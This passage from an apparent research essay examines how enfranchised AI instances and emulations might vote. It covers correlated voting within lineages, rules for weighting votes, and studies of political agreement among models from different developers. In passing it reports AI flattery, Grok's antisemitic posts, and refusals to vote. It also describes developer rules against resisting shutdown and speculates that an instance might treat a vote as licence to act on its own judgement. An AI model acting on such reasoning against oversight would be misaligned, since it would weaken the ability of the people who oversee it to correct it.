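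*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) gives the best recent evidence on how memory affects an agent's behaviour. The researchers ran fifty agents on one model, gave each a fixed persona and let it write its own memory. The agents had no task and could message one another freely. When the researchers gave one agent another's memory, its measured behaviour moved about 60% of the way towards the other's. Swapping personas had a slightly smaller effect. Much of the difference between instances with identical weights therefore comes from the text they carry, and much of that text may come from the people they work for.

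Alisch and colleagues ran the same fifty personas ten times from the same starting point. Individual agents built up very different histories, yet 32 of 37 measures of the group's overall behaviour stayed stable. The researchers did not ask the agents about politics. If votes followed the same pattern, one instance's vote would be hard to predict, but the total for its lineage would be fairly easy to predict.

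Personas also produce less variety than their number suggests. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026), simulated citizens judged the same policy proposals as the real people they stood in for, and varied less than those people in all 270 fits of the statistical model. *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* (2026) reports that persona agents are too similar within a social group and too different between groups. On a score that rises as members of a group become more alike and groups become more distinct, the agents got 0.19 and humans −0.02. A lineage whose instances play many characters might therefore divide into several small blocs, one for each type of character.

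The same work found that a written memory does not ensure that experience has a lasting effect on an agent. It proposes storing experience in a small set of extra weights for each agent, as well as in text. Instances that learn this way could diverge further than those in most of these experiments. Emulations might too, because their simulated brains would change as they learned.

### Who would hold the vote

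How much a lineage's unity matters depends on what gets a vote. Even "one vote per instance" is hard to apply, because it is unclear what counts as an instance. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) compares several candidates, including the model itself, a piece of hardware running it, and the model as it runs in a single conversation. It favours the single conversation, but if each conversation had a vote, anyone could create voters by opening more chat windows. Counting machines is no easier, since the same hardware can run separate models (*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, 2026).

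Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a Claude agent that makes seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow home internet connection, and ask whether the law should treat them as one agent or eighteen. They want legal penalties to fall on units with stable, coherent goals, and they think models, instances and conversations do not reliably have such goals. They propose an "algorithmic corporation", which humans would own and AI systems would run. Its managers would risk losing its money and computing power if they gave control to an AI with different goals, so they would share control only with AIs that had the same goals. They propose this for liability and do not suggest giving these corporations a vote. If lawmakers did, copies that agreed would tend to share one vote, unless their owner registered many corporations with the same goals.

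One vote per instance gives the most power to whoever copies fastest, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes, and correlation between copies' votes makes this worse. By the square-root rule, quadrupling the number of independent voters only doubles the lead, but quadrupling the number of correlated copies nearly quadruples it. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a parallel problem with a basic income, which fast-copying minds could quickly exhaust. They think a state could avoid that only by restricting copying, treating digital minds less generously than humans, or both. Either course conflicts with principles that people apply to one another. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a narrower rule that would limit the political power of illegally made copies.

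*Ideas wanted*, a discussion of democracy among emulations on the forum LessWrong, includes a proposal to delay a copy's vote until it has diverged from the original. Others replied that emulations could be designed not to diverge, and that competition would favour these designs. A required amount of divergence would also be easy to fake. If a government dictated how copies must differ so that they would vote differently, it would in effect be setting the policy itself.

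Lawmakers could instead give less weight to votes from similar minds. Suppose each ballot in a lineage of N copies counted for 1 ÷ (1 + (N − 1)r), where r is the correlation between the copies' votes. The lineage would then have as many votes as its effective number of voters, and large lineages would gain almost nothing by making more copies. But officials would need to know r, which is hard to measure when ballots are secret. A lineage could lower its r by disagreeing on trivial measures and still unite on important ones. A copy that persuaded its siblings would reduce the weight of all their votes. The rule would also be very hard to extend to humans, because it would penalise any church or union whose members voted together.

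Giving each lineage a single vote would remove any advantage from having more copies. The copies could cast it as their majority prefers or divide it in proportion to their views. The table shows the lead a lineage would contribute under each rule if it split 61 to 39 and had an r of 0.05.

| Rule | Lead from 1 million copies | Lead from 10 million copies |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per instance | 220,000 | 2,200,000 |
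| Votes discounted for similarity | about 4 | about 4 |
| One vote per lineage, majority decides | 1 | 1 |
| One vote per lineage, divided in proportion | 0.22 | 0.22 |

With one vote per lineage, a million copies of one mind would have no more say than one human, which is hard to defend if each copy has interests of its own. The rule would also give developers a reason to make many models instead of many copies. A company could make a thousand slightly retrained versions of one model and register each as its own lineage, so lawmakers would have to decide how different two models must be to count as two voters.

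## Estimating how far models from different makers agree

Even if every lineage voted as a bloc, digital voters would form a single bloc only if the lineages agreed. Researchers keep finding signs of monoculture, even though several competing companies train the leading models. In a monoculture, separately built models give the same answers, or make the same errors, more often than independent models would.

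### Why separately built models might converge

Different developers train their models on much of the same text. The Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo models come from four organisations, but all were trained on overlapping collections that include Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), GitHub, books and Wikipedia, according to *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026). Models of this size need so much text that their training data cannot be fully independent.

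Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tried to find out how much convergence starts in pretraining. They took a Llama model straight from pretraining and trained it further on about a thousand example exchanges. Thirty of these showed it how to lay out a metaphor, but none dealt with the five topics they planned to test. The model then favoured one comparison for each of four topics, such as a river for time, presumably because of its pretraining. Adding one example of the favourite raised its share to between 48% and 92% of answers. One example comparing time to a sandwich had no effect, and implausible comparisons like that took hold only after five to seven repetitions. Pretraining may therefore give models common leanings that later training brings out, though developers can apparently train in different ones with modest effort. However, the study tested metaphors,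 which are very different from political views.

Feedback training, in which raters score a model's answers, is another possible cause, because developers tend to reward the same helpful and inoffensive style. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, considers it the leading explanation for political convergence. He cites findings that models start near the political centre after pretraining and move left with further training. He also argues that training text cannot be the main cause, because Chinese and Western models converge when he questions them in German. This follows only if Chinese and Western developers train on different text.

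Developers can also train one model on another's answers, which is called distillation. Fortier and colleagues did this on a tiny scale when they had Claude write the metaphors for their Llama model. Developers may also do this unintentionally, because the web now contains a lot of AI-written text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models, but hidden distillation, whether deliberate or not, might explain the result.

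Differences in style would do little to divide the vote, because a ballot records none of the wording. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared answers from 18 models on a scale where 1 means that two different models' answers are as alike as two answers from one model, and 0 means they are no more alike than answers picked at random. Overall meaning scored 0.91, while one measure of shared wording scored 0.34. Between 2024 and 2026, models' answers became less alike on most of the measures that changed, but more alike in overall meaning. The 0.91 probably overstates how far the models share opinions, because the method behind it mostly tracks topic. Matching the answers sentence by sentence fitted human judgments of meaning better and gave a score of about 0.8.

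### Answers to political questions

Barmettler's study is the most useful source on political agreement because he gave models both a questionnaire and a set of real ballots. The questionnaire was Smartvote, which matches Swiss voters with candidates by asking both about policy. Nearly everyone who won a seat in the National Council in 2023 had filled it in. Barmettler put its 75 questions to 72 models and kept the 66 models that gave enough usable answers. These came from 27 model families and five countries. He compared their answers with those of 184 elected members from the six main parties.

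All 66 models clustered a little to the left of parliament's centre, nearest the Green Liberals and the Centre party. In four of the six parties, members varied more on the main left–right axis than the models did. Neither a model's country of origin nor its licence (open or closed) predicted its position, and newer versions did not move consistently in either direction. Barmettler then compared one flagship model from each of 19 families. The average agreement between two of these models was 92.3%, compared with 88.6% between two politicians from the same party.

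Those percentages make the agreement sound closer than it was. Smartvote has four possible answers, and Barmettler's score falls with the square of the distance between two answers. "Yes" and "no" count as 0% agreement, but "rather yes" and "rather no" count as 75%. Two people choosing answers at random would score about 69%. Models that avoid strong opinions would therefore score well even if they leaned opposite ways, so the result does not show that rival models take the same side more often than party colleagues do.

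In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) found similar agreement without a questionnaire. Before Sweden's September 2026 election, they asked six models to write essays, speeches, social media posts and other texts about 107 policy proposals. Another model classified each text, and they averaged the results on a scale from +2 (entirely in favour) to −2 (entirely against). Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar scores across the proposals, each with an average correlation of about 0.8 with the other five models. ChatGPT's average correlation was 0.77. It differed mainly by writing balanced texts, which were the majority on 77 of the 107 proposals.

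Grok's average correlation was only 0.63. It averaged +1.22 on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, while the other five models averaged −0.03. It was also more supportive than the others of harsher criminal sentences and easier deportation. If votes followed these texts, Grok's instances would often vote differently from the other models' instances on migration, crime and gender, and much less often on other subjects.

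Votes probably would not follow these profiles, however. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although the two proposals point in opposite political directions. No model wrote mostly critical texts about any of the 107 proposals when the request was neutral. The models seem to have argued for whatever proposal the request named, which would make their profiles correlate whether or not they shared political views. Bruinsma and colleagues had also not yet finished checking the automatic classifications against human ones.

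### Votes on real measures

Barmettler's second test comes much closer to an election. Swiss citizens vote on national measures several times a year, and the government sends them a booklet about every proposal. For each of 48 referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026, he gave nine flagship models the short summary from the booklet and asked for a yes or a no. Gemini refused almost every time in the main test, which left eight models.

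The left-wing lean largely disappeared in the referendum votes. Most models agreed most often with the recommendations of centrist and centre-right parties, and a model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted. GPT-5.4 matched the popular result in 97.9% of the referendums and Grok in 60.4%, with the other six in between. Grok voted yes on 3 of the 48 measures and Mistral on 8. Each rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates, so Barmettler attributes their votes to a bias against change.

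The language of the booklet also affected how the models voted. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 97.9% of the measures, but Llama did so on only 58% and Mistral on 50%. Llama voted yes on 65% of the measures in German and 94% in Italian. In a country with several official languages, a lineage like Llama's could therefore split by language even if all its instances had the same memories.

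Barmettler's totals let us work out how often some pairs of models agreed. GPT-5.4 voted against the popular result once, and Grok matched it 29 times. If Grok also voted against the popular result on the vote where GPT-5.4 did, the two agreed on 30 votes. Otherwise, they agreed on 28. GPT-5.4 voted yes 23 times and Grok 3 times, so they disagreed on at least 20 of the 48 votes. They therefore agreed on 28, or 58%. Two independent voters with the same yes rates would agree on about 52%.

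The same kind of arithmetic gives results for other pairs:

| Pair | Votes in agreement (of 48) | Share | Expected from yes rates alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and Claude | 45 or 47 | 94% or 98% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 and Mistral | 33 | 69% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 and Grok | 28 | 58% | 52% |
| Claude and Grok | 27 | 56% | 50% |
| Mistral and Grok | 37 to 43 | 77% to 90% | 79% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude voted almost identically. Mistral and Grok also agreed often, but perhaps only because both voted no on nearly everything. Agreement between the two pairs was much lower.

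Suppose the six models that answered all 48 questions had one vote each. The totals imply that 22 measures passed and 26 failed. The models voted yes 70% of the time on measures that passed and no 87% of the time on those that failed. Their mean cohesion must therefore have been at least 0.59, compared with about 0.31 for six people voting by coin toss. This makes them fairly united, though short of the 0.8 that Janda calls highly cohesive in a party. The models also mostly voted with the winning side, so digital voters like these would usually have enlarged the human majority.

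Memory may account for much of this agreement, since the models' training text could have included the referendum results. Barmettler checked whether models matched the result less often in referendums held after their release, and found no significant drop. But the two models he gives figures for, Llama and Command A, had only eight such referendums each, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 came out much later than either. In the 13 closest referendums, where the winning side got 55% or less, GPT-5.4 and Claude each matched the result 12 times. It is hard to see how a short summary could reveal the winner of so many close votes. If these two models remembered the results, their near-perfect agreement is weak evidence about their politics.

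Barmettler also tested only eight models in one country, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced theirs. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and colleagues, 2026) had models vote on 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish parliamentary motions. The models clustered tightly between the centre-left and the centre, away from right-wing conservative parties, so a concrete proposal does not always remove the lean. But most of these models were small and are now old, so their politics may simply have differed from those of Barmettler's flagship models.

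Rival models disagreed far more about the United Nations. In *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) gave four models the text of 5,555 General Assembly resolutions and let them support, oppose or abstain. GPT-5 supported 97.3% of the resolutions, Gemini 88.5%, Claude Sonnet 77.8% and DeepSeek 37.8%. These rates imply that GPT-5 and Gemini agreed on at least 86% of the resolutions, and GPT-5 and DeepSeek on at most 41%. The Assembly had adopted all of the resolutions, so DeepSeek departed from the majority on most of them.

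In the Swiss test, by contrast, a DeepSeek model voted yes slightly more often than no, and Grok and Mistral were the usual dissenters. A model that stands apart in one set of votes may be near the middle in another. This makes a permanent single bloc less likely and any estimate from one set of votes unreliable.

### Models that decline to vote

Barmettler had to leave Gemini out of his main comparison because it refused to answer 98% of the time. These refusals probably come from training against taking sides, which *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) describes as widespread among developers. In an election, refusing to answer would amount to abstaining, so most of a digital electorate could simply not vote.

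How often a model refuses depends heavily on how somebody asks. Gemini refused less, only 13% of the time, when Barmettler gave it the full German booklet instead of the summary, but Grok refused more often when it had more to read. In the Swedish study, where the models had to write a text without having to take a side, they refused only 0.9% of requests. When Chupilkin offered abstention as an official option, Claude Sonnet chose it for 18.7% of the resolutions and GPT-5 for 1.5%.

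These figures are a poor guide to turnout among digital minds with a vote of their own. Developers train models to withhold their views partly so that they don't influence users, and a secret ballot wouldn't influence anyone. But if the habit did lead models to abstain, it would affect some lineages more than others, and that could decide elections. Suppose three developers each run ten million instances. One lineage votes 90% yes, another votes 90% no, and the third abstains, so the digital vote is tied. If the third developer then retrains its model to vote, without telling any instance which way, and 60% of its instances vote yes, yes wins the digital vote by two million.

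### Shared mistakes and the choice of baseline

Much of the research on monoculture concerns wrong answers, because accurate models will agree on the right ones. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If that trend continued, the most capable digital minds would be the most likely to share misconceptions.

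Forecasts show the same pattern. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Three forecasters whose errors correlate at 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones, by the formula for the effective number of voters. All three models also tended to overestimate how likely events were. Removing the questions whose answers they had probably seen in training hardly changed the result, though the models are now old.

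However, an error correlation can be high even when forecasters don't think alike. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have a correlation of 1, because each outcome would put them wrong by the same amount in the same direction. Surprising events can also raise the correlation, because nearly everyone gets them wrong.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, turn this kind of problem into a general challenge, and Garg had also worked on the earlier study by Kim and colleagues. They point out that "too much agreement" means more than some baseline, and that researchers have to choose the baseline. A common choice is based only on how accurate each model is. If two models are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the baseline expects both to be right or both to be wrong with probability

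p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Suppose half the questions on a test are so easy that every model gets them right, and the other half are so hard that each model has an independent 50% chance. Every model then scores 75%. The formula predicts that two models will both be right or both be wrong on 62.5% of the questions, but the true figure is 75%, because they always match on the easy half. A researcher using this baseline would report 12.5 percentage points of monoculture among models that had no connection to each other.

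Jo and colleagues reanalysed the kind of data Kim and colleagues had used, with a baseline that estimates each question's difficulty. Most of the excess correlations shrank sharply, and some became slightly negative.

That does not prove the models are independent, because the difficulty estimates come from the models themselves. If every model in the sample has the same blind spot, the questions it affects will look hard for everyone. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this by analysing OpenAI's models alone. The correlation between those models fell to the level of noise, then reappeared as they added models from other companies. Monoculture is therefore hardest to detect where all the models are alike. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. They advise deciding in advance, on theoretical grounds, what kinds of agreement the baseline should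 allow for, and then checking whether the finding holds under other reasonable choices.

With votes, allowing for the popularity of each measure can completely change the estimate of how far models agree. From their yes rates alone, you would expect GPT-5.4 and Claude to agree on 24 of the 48 Swiss referendums, but they agreed on 45 or 47. Both nearly always matched the popular result, and two otherwise independent voters who matched it as often would agree on about 45. The models are close to being one voter by the first baseline, but the second shows that they have almost nothing in common beyond siding with the Swiss majority. The second baseline fits the definition of a voting bloc better. It also comes from people, unlike the difficulty estimates, so a blind spot shared by all the models can't be built into it.

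### Facts, values and interests

Agreement on facts is weaker evidence of a bloc than agreement on values. Models may give the same answer to a physics question because only one answer is right. Voters who agree on the facts can still vote against each other, as when a landlord and a tenant both expect rent control to lower rents. Shared factual errors matter most among voters who already want the same thing. If every lineage cared about flood safety and wrongly believed that a dam was about to fail, they would all vote to demolish it.

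The best evidence on how far models agree when there is no right answer comes from Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*. They had 18 models from 11 developers rank the sentences of 120 web documents by importance, then compared the top choices with passages that human readers had highlighted for their own purposes. When each reader or model picked 14 sentences from a typical document of 70, two readers had about 4 picks in common, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 had nearly 9.

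Some of that overlap arises because everybody favours sentences of certain lengths in certain places. Nakayashiki and Watanabe subtracted it to get a score for excess agreement:

| Pair | Excess agreement |
|---|---|
| Two human readers | 0.04 |
| Two models from 2024 | 0.06 |
| Typical pair among all 18 models | 0.09 |
| Two models from 2026 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.4 and a second run of itself | 0.27 |

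By this measure, two rival flagship models are nearly as similar to each other as one of them is to itself. The comparison somewhat overstates how independent the readers are of one another, because the models all had the same instructions and the readers had none. Selecting the models' sentences the same way as the readers' also halved the gap between the two groups. Even so, the rise in agreement between models since 2024 suggests that political tests on older models may understate how much current ones agree.

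Models can share a value and still divide over it. Every model tested in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) was risk-averse when choosing investments, but some companies' models were more so than others'. Lineages with such preferences might all vote against a reckless proposal but split over a moderately risky one.

Digital minds from different makers might also find it easier than humans do to agree on purpose. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), pairs of different models gave matching answers 37% of the time when they only had to pick something. When asked to coordinate, they matched 53% of the time, compared with 31% for human subjects. Digital minds that wanted to unite behind one candidate could perhaps do so without communicating. However, the models in the experiment had no reason to prefer one answer to another, whereas voters usually have a preference.

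None of these results shows what the models would want for themselves, because a questionnaire records what a model writes when asked, not what it has at stake. Even the stated views can depend on the model's job. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that a model's ranking of countries shifts with the setting it is working in, whereas earlier researchers had argued that models develop coherent values that converge across developers.

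Experiments come closer to measuring interests when the models' choices have consequences for them. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models choose between tasks and then carry out the ones they chose. The models tended to avoid tedious work and to prefer tasks that involved the kind of text they write when free to write anything. These preferences were stronger and more coherent in more capable models, and the training objectives did not explain many of them. If digital minds kept such preferences, lineages that disagreed about Swiss referendums might still vote the same way on a limit to repetitive work.

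## Finding what pulls models from different makers apart

Rival developers train on much of the same text, but each writes its own description of the values its models should have, and some must follow government restrictions on their models' answers about politics. Either the descriptions or the restrictions could divide digital voters who would otherwise agree.

### What developers ask of their models

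*Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers around the world have begun to publish their value specifications. Three American ones show how much they can differ. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, mostly describes the character Anthropic hopes its model Claude will have. OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company reorganised around five values in October 2026, relies more on rules. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new version with the old and concludes that the contrast with Anthropic's approach has, if anything, widened. Microsoft's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* dates from September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that Microsoft intends the code for models from 2027 onwards,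 so it cannot explain how any current model behaves.

All three companies want their models to accept human oversight. Under OpenAI's new Model Spec, GPT must support attempts to oversee, correct or shut it down, and should report any disagreement openly. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft's draft bars its models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine legitimate oversight and, for now, ranks this above Claude's other ethical commitments, though Claude may object and may refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong. If this training works, the three companies' models should vote together for a ballot measure to keep an off-switch for AI systems.

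The companies differ more over whether a model should act on its own idea of what is good. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". It wants GPT to follow a chain of command instead. The Spec's fixed rules come first, then OpenAI's other instructions, then those of the business that builds a product on the model, and then the user's. In the new version of the Spec, OpenAI also warns against a model that privately decides "what future society should choose", because that would replace people's judgement with the model's.

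A voter helps to decide what society should choose. An instance that took this passage literally might vote as its principal wished, or abstain. But the passage was written for a model that serves people and has no vote. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI also asks for good judgement in situations that instructions do not cover. An instance could argue that lawmakers had asked for its judgement by giving it the vote.

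Anthropic wants Claude to have good values of its own and to act on them within limits, which leaves more room for an independent vote. But Claude's constitution also includes reasons for it to hesitate. Anthropic writes that copies with the same weights make highly correlated choices, so their mistakes compound. It also urges extreme caution about giving AI systems high-stakes power that people could not take back, and a permanent right to vote might count as such power.

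Anthropic and OpenAI give their models similar instructions on party politics. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. Anthropic asks Claude to behave like most professionals who deal with the public, by giving balanced information and not volunteering opinions on heated issues. Both rules are about what a model tells other people, so they don't settle how it should vote.

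The companies disagree most about what a model should think of its own status. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, from October 2025, calls the assistant "fundamentally a tool". Even so, Joanne Jang, who then led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, wrote in *Some Thoughts on Human-AI Relationships* (2025) that the company wanted ChatGPT to treat its own consciousness as an open question, though its models often just answered no. Anthropic tells Claude that its moral status is deeply uncertain and that the company takes the question seriously. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, argued in *We Must Build AI for People; Not to Be a Person* (2025) that developers should avoid building systems that seem conscious.

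These differences could matter a lot in a vote on letting digital minds own property, though hardly at all in one on road tolls. A mind that regards itself as a tool has less reason to support property rights for digital minds than one that thinks it may have interests. This is only an inference from the texts, however, and training can produce a model whose view of itself differs from the one its developer wrote down.

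### How closely models follow the text

OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 and 2026 that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, which the Spec prohibited. Comparing specifications can therefore suggest where models might disagree, but finding out whether they do requires testing the models.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues ran the largest such test in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025). They generated more than 300,000 requests in which a model could not fully satisfy two reasonable values, such as business effectiveness and social equity. They gave these requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and scored how strongly each response favoured either value. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of the requests.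 Claude models tended to favour ethical responsibility, while OpenAI's models gave more weight to efficiency.

Many ballot measures involve a choice like the one between efficiency and equity, so these differences could well divide lineages. But the researchers designed the requests to provoke disagreement, so the total does not measure how often models would disagree about ordinary ballot measures. OpenAI's models also disagreed with one another despite sharing a specification, especially where it was ambiguous or contradicted itself. Some of the disagreement between different companies' models may likewise come from models filling gaps in their specifications differently, rather than from values that anyone chose.

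A developer can also change a model's politics without retraining it. In July 2025 xAI added a line to Grok's standing instructions telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, then removed the line within days, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages. Such instructions reach every instance at once. They could have caused Grok's texts to differ from other models' on migration and crime in the Swedish study, but the study cannot show whether the cause was instructions, training or something else.

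### Chinese and American models

China's government requires the country's developers to build socialist values into their models. If this fully worked, Chinese and American models would form opposing blocs. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a divide by giving ten models from each country two surveys that people in both countries had already answered. One measures how much people care about values such as loyalty, purity and protecting others from harm. The other consists of 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether acts such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism can be justified.

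Each model took each survey 20 times in each language. The researchers averaged its answers and compared their pattern with each person's, using a similarity score that runs from −1 to 1 and ignores any general habit of giving high or low ratings. All 20 models were closer to the Americans than to the Chinese participants. On the World Values Survey questions, the models' average similarity score was about 0.30 higher with Americans than with Chinese people. This gap was roughly 0.315 for American models and 0.285 for Chinese ones, a difference of only 0.03. On the other survey, a model's country of origin made no detectable difference to the gap.

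Like the American respondents, the models were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than the Chinese respondents were, and less accepting of corporal punishment. The Chinese models were slightly more accepting of homosexuality than the American ones. Haslett and colleagues speculate that the models resemble the Americans because about half of the text on the web is in English, because Chinese developers may have trained their models on the output of American ones, and because training a model to be harmless pushes it towards the concern with harm that Americans expressed more strongly.

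Neither survey covered the subjects Chinese censors care about most. Haslett and colleagues could not use some of the World Values Survey's questions, including those on security and political regimes, because Chinese respondents had not answered them.

In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine small models, seven of them Chinese, on those subjects, with topics such as Taiwan, Xinjiang, Tibet and the 2019 Hong Kong protests. The models usually had to describe a picture, but in some trials they were given only a name and had to introduce the person or event. Claude Opus 4.7 then judged whether each of 21,708 answers advanced the Chinese government's official account. One such answer described the tanks in Beijing in 1989 as a military parade.

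The Chinese models gave state-aligned answers 12.89% of the time, compared with 3.98% for the other two models. On politically sensitive pictures, the rates were 18.38% and 5.92%. On pictures that touched on politics but were permitted by the authorities, such as the standard portrait of Mao, they were 3.54% and 0.37%. If the gap came from general differences in ability or training text, you would expect it to be similar for both kinds of picture.

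The language of the request mattered about as much as the model's origin:

| Models | State-aligned answers, English requests | State-aligned answers, Chinese requests |
|---|---|---|
| Seven Chinese models | 7.1% | 18.7% |
| Two other models | 1.6% | 6.4% |

A non-Chinese model answering in Chinese took the official line nearly as often as a Chinese model answering in English. Censorship of the Chinese text that all these models learned from might explain this. In a digital electorate, instances from the same lineage could therefore divide on these subjects depending on the language they work in.

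The size of the origin effect is uncertain. Chinese models took the official line 3.2 times as often as the others by Claude's judgements, but only 1.6 times as often by those of GPT-5.5 and of a panel of human experts who checked 200 answers. With only two non-Chinese models for comparison, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The true rates for both groups are probably higher than the AI judges' figures, because each AI judge missed more than half of the state-aligned answers that the human majority identified.

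The effect may be growing, at least at one company. Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, the share of state-aligned answers rose from 4.8% to 7.2%, then 21.4%, then 33.0%.

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl and colleagues (2026) found a broader effect of origin. They asked models to describe many prominent and controversial people from recent history, then measured how favourable the descriptions were. Western and non-Western models differed over people involved in geopolitical conflicts. The same model could describe a person more or less favourably in Chinese than in English. American models also differed among themselves on matters such as inclusion and social inequality.

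These findings are compatible because they concern different subjects. A Chinese model can give a typical American's answer about divorce and still repeat Beijing's account of Xinjiang. The surveys covered private morality, where Chinese developers seem to have left the leanings common to AI models largely unchanged. Yang and colleagues chose topics because the state censors them. Buyl and colleagues asked about public figures, many of whom are controversial because governments disagree about them. The studies also make different comparisons. Two models' answers can both be closer to Americans' answers than to Chinese people's and still differ on a particular politician.

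The same explanation fits Barmettler's finding that country of origin did not predict a model's position on Swiss policy, since Chinese censors have little reason to care about issues such as Swiss pensions. Even in foreign affairs, a Chinese model can vote differently from its government. In Chupilkin's test, DeepSeek did not support most of the General Assembly resolutions, although China votes for most of those the Assembly adopts.

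Suppose a vote were held on recognising Taiwan, with equal numbers of instances from Chinese and non-Chinese models. If every state-aligned answer became a vote for Beijing's position and every other answer a vote against, 18% of the Chinese group and 6% of the non-Chinese group would vote for it. The overlap between origin and vote would be about 0.19, and most of each group would vote against Beijing's position. If the rates were instead 33%, as for the newest Qwen model, and 4%, the overall rate for non-Chinese models, the overlap would be about 0.37. These figures are very rough, because a model that describes a protest accurately might still vote for Beijing's position, and the AI judges missed many state-aligned answers.

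Few elections outside East Asia would include such a measure, so for now Chinese control would seldom divide digital voters. But a government could add more subjects, and other governments also try to influence models. In July 2025 President Trump ordered American federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. That gives developers who want government contracts a commercial reason to adjust their models' politics, even if no law requires it.

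### Architecture and emulations

Architecture, the internal design of a network, probably has much less effect on political answers. Measuring that effect would require training two differently designed networks on the same text, with the same feedback, and comparing their politics, but developers normally change several things at once. The newest Qwen model in the study by Yang and colleagues has a new architecture and gave the most state-aligned answers, but it is also larger than its predecessors and was trained differently. They therefore list architecture as a possible confounding factor and do not claim that it caused the rise.

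Differences in architecture may have only a small effect, because both stages of training reward the same behaviour whatever the network's design. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models shared errors even when their designs differed. Architecture might have a larger indirect effect if, for example, a design lets instances keep learning after release, which would allow their views to move further apart.

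Emulations would differ from one another because the people scanned did, and no developer would have trained the emulations towards a common standard. If engineers scanned a random sample of a country's population and made the same number of copies of each person, the emulations would at first divide on most measures much as the country did.

Equal copying is a demanding condition, though. Suppose engineers scan 1,000 people, and employers like one of them so much that her copies make up half of all emulations, with the other half spread evenly among the remaining 999. If copies of the same person vote alike, the effective number of voters is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares:

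1 ÷ (0.5² + 999 × 0.0005²) ≈ 4

A thousand scanned people would then have about as much independent variation as four. If the other 999 split evenly on a measure, the emulations would vote 75 to 25 for the side the favourite preferred. The competition Shulman expects between lineages would push towards an outcome like this. Even if everyone were copied equally, emulations might lean the same way on measures about technology, because volunteers for an early brain scan would probably be more enthusiastic about technology than most people.

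### How a mind trained to be neutral would vote

Much of the political training developers give their models is meant to stop them from taking sides. Its effect on a vote would depend on whether it changes what a model favours or only what it tells people. OpenAI's 2025 research on political bias appears to deal mainly with what models tell people. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* reports that the research aims to stop the model from acting as if it had political opinions, amplifying a user's emotional language, or covering only one side of a contested topic. A model could avoid all three behaviours and still favour one side in a secret ballot.

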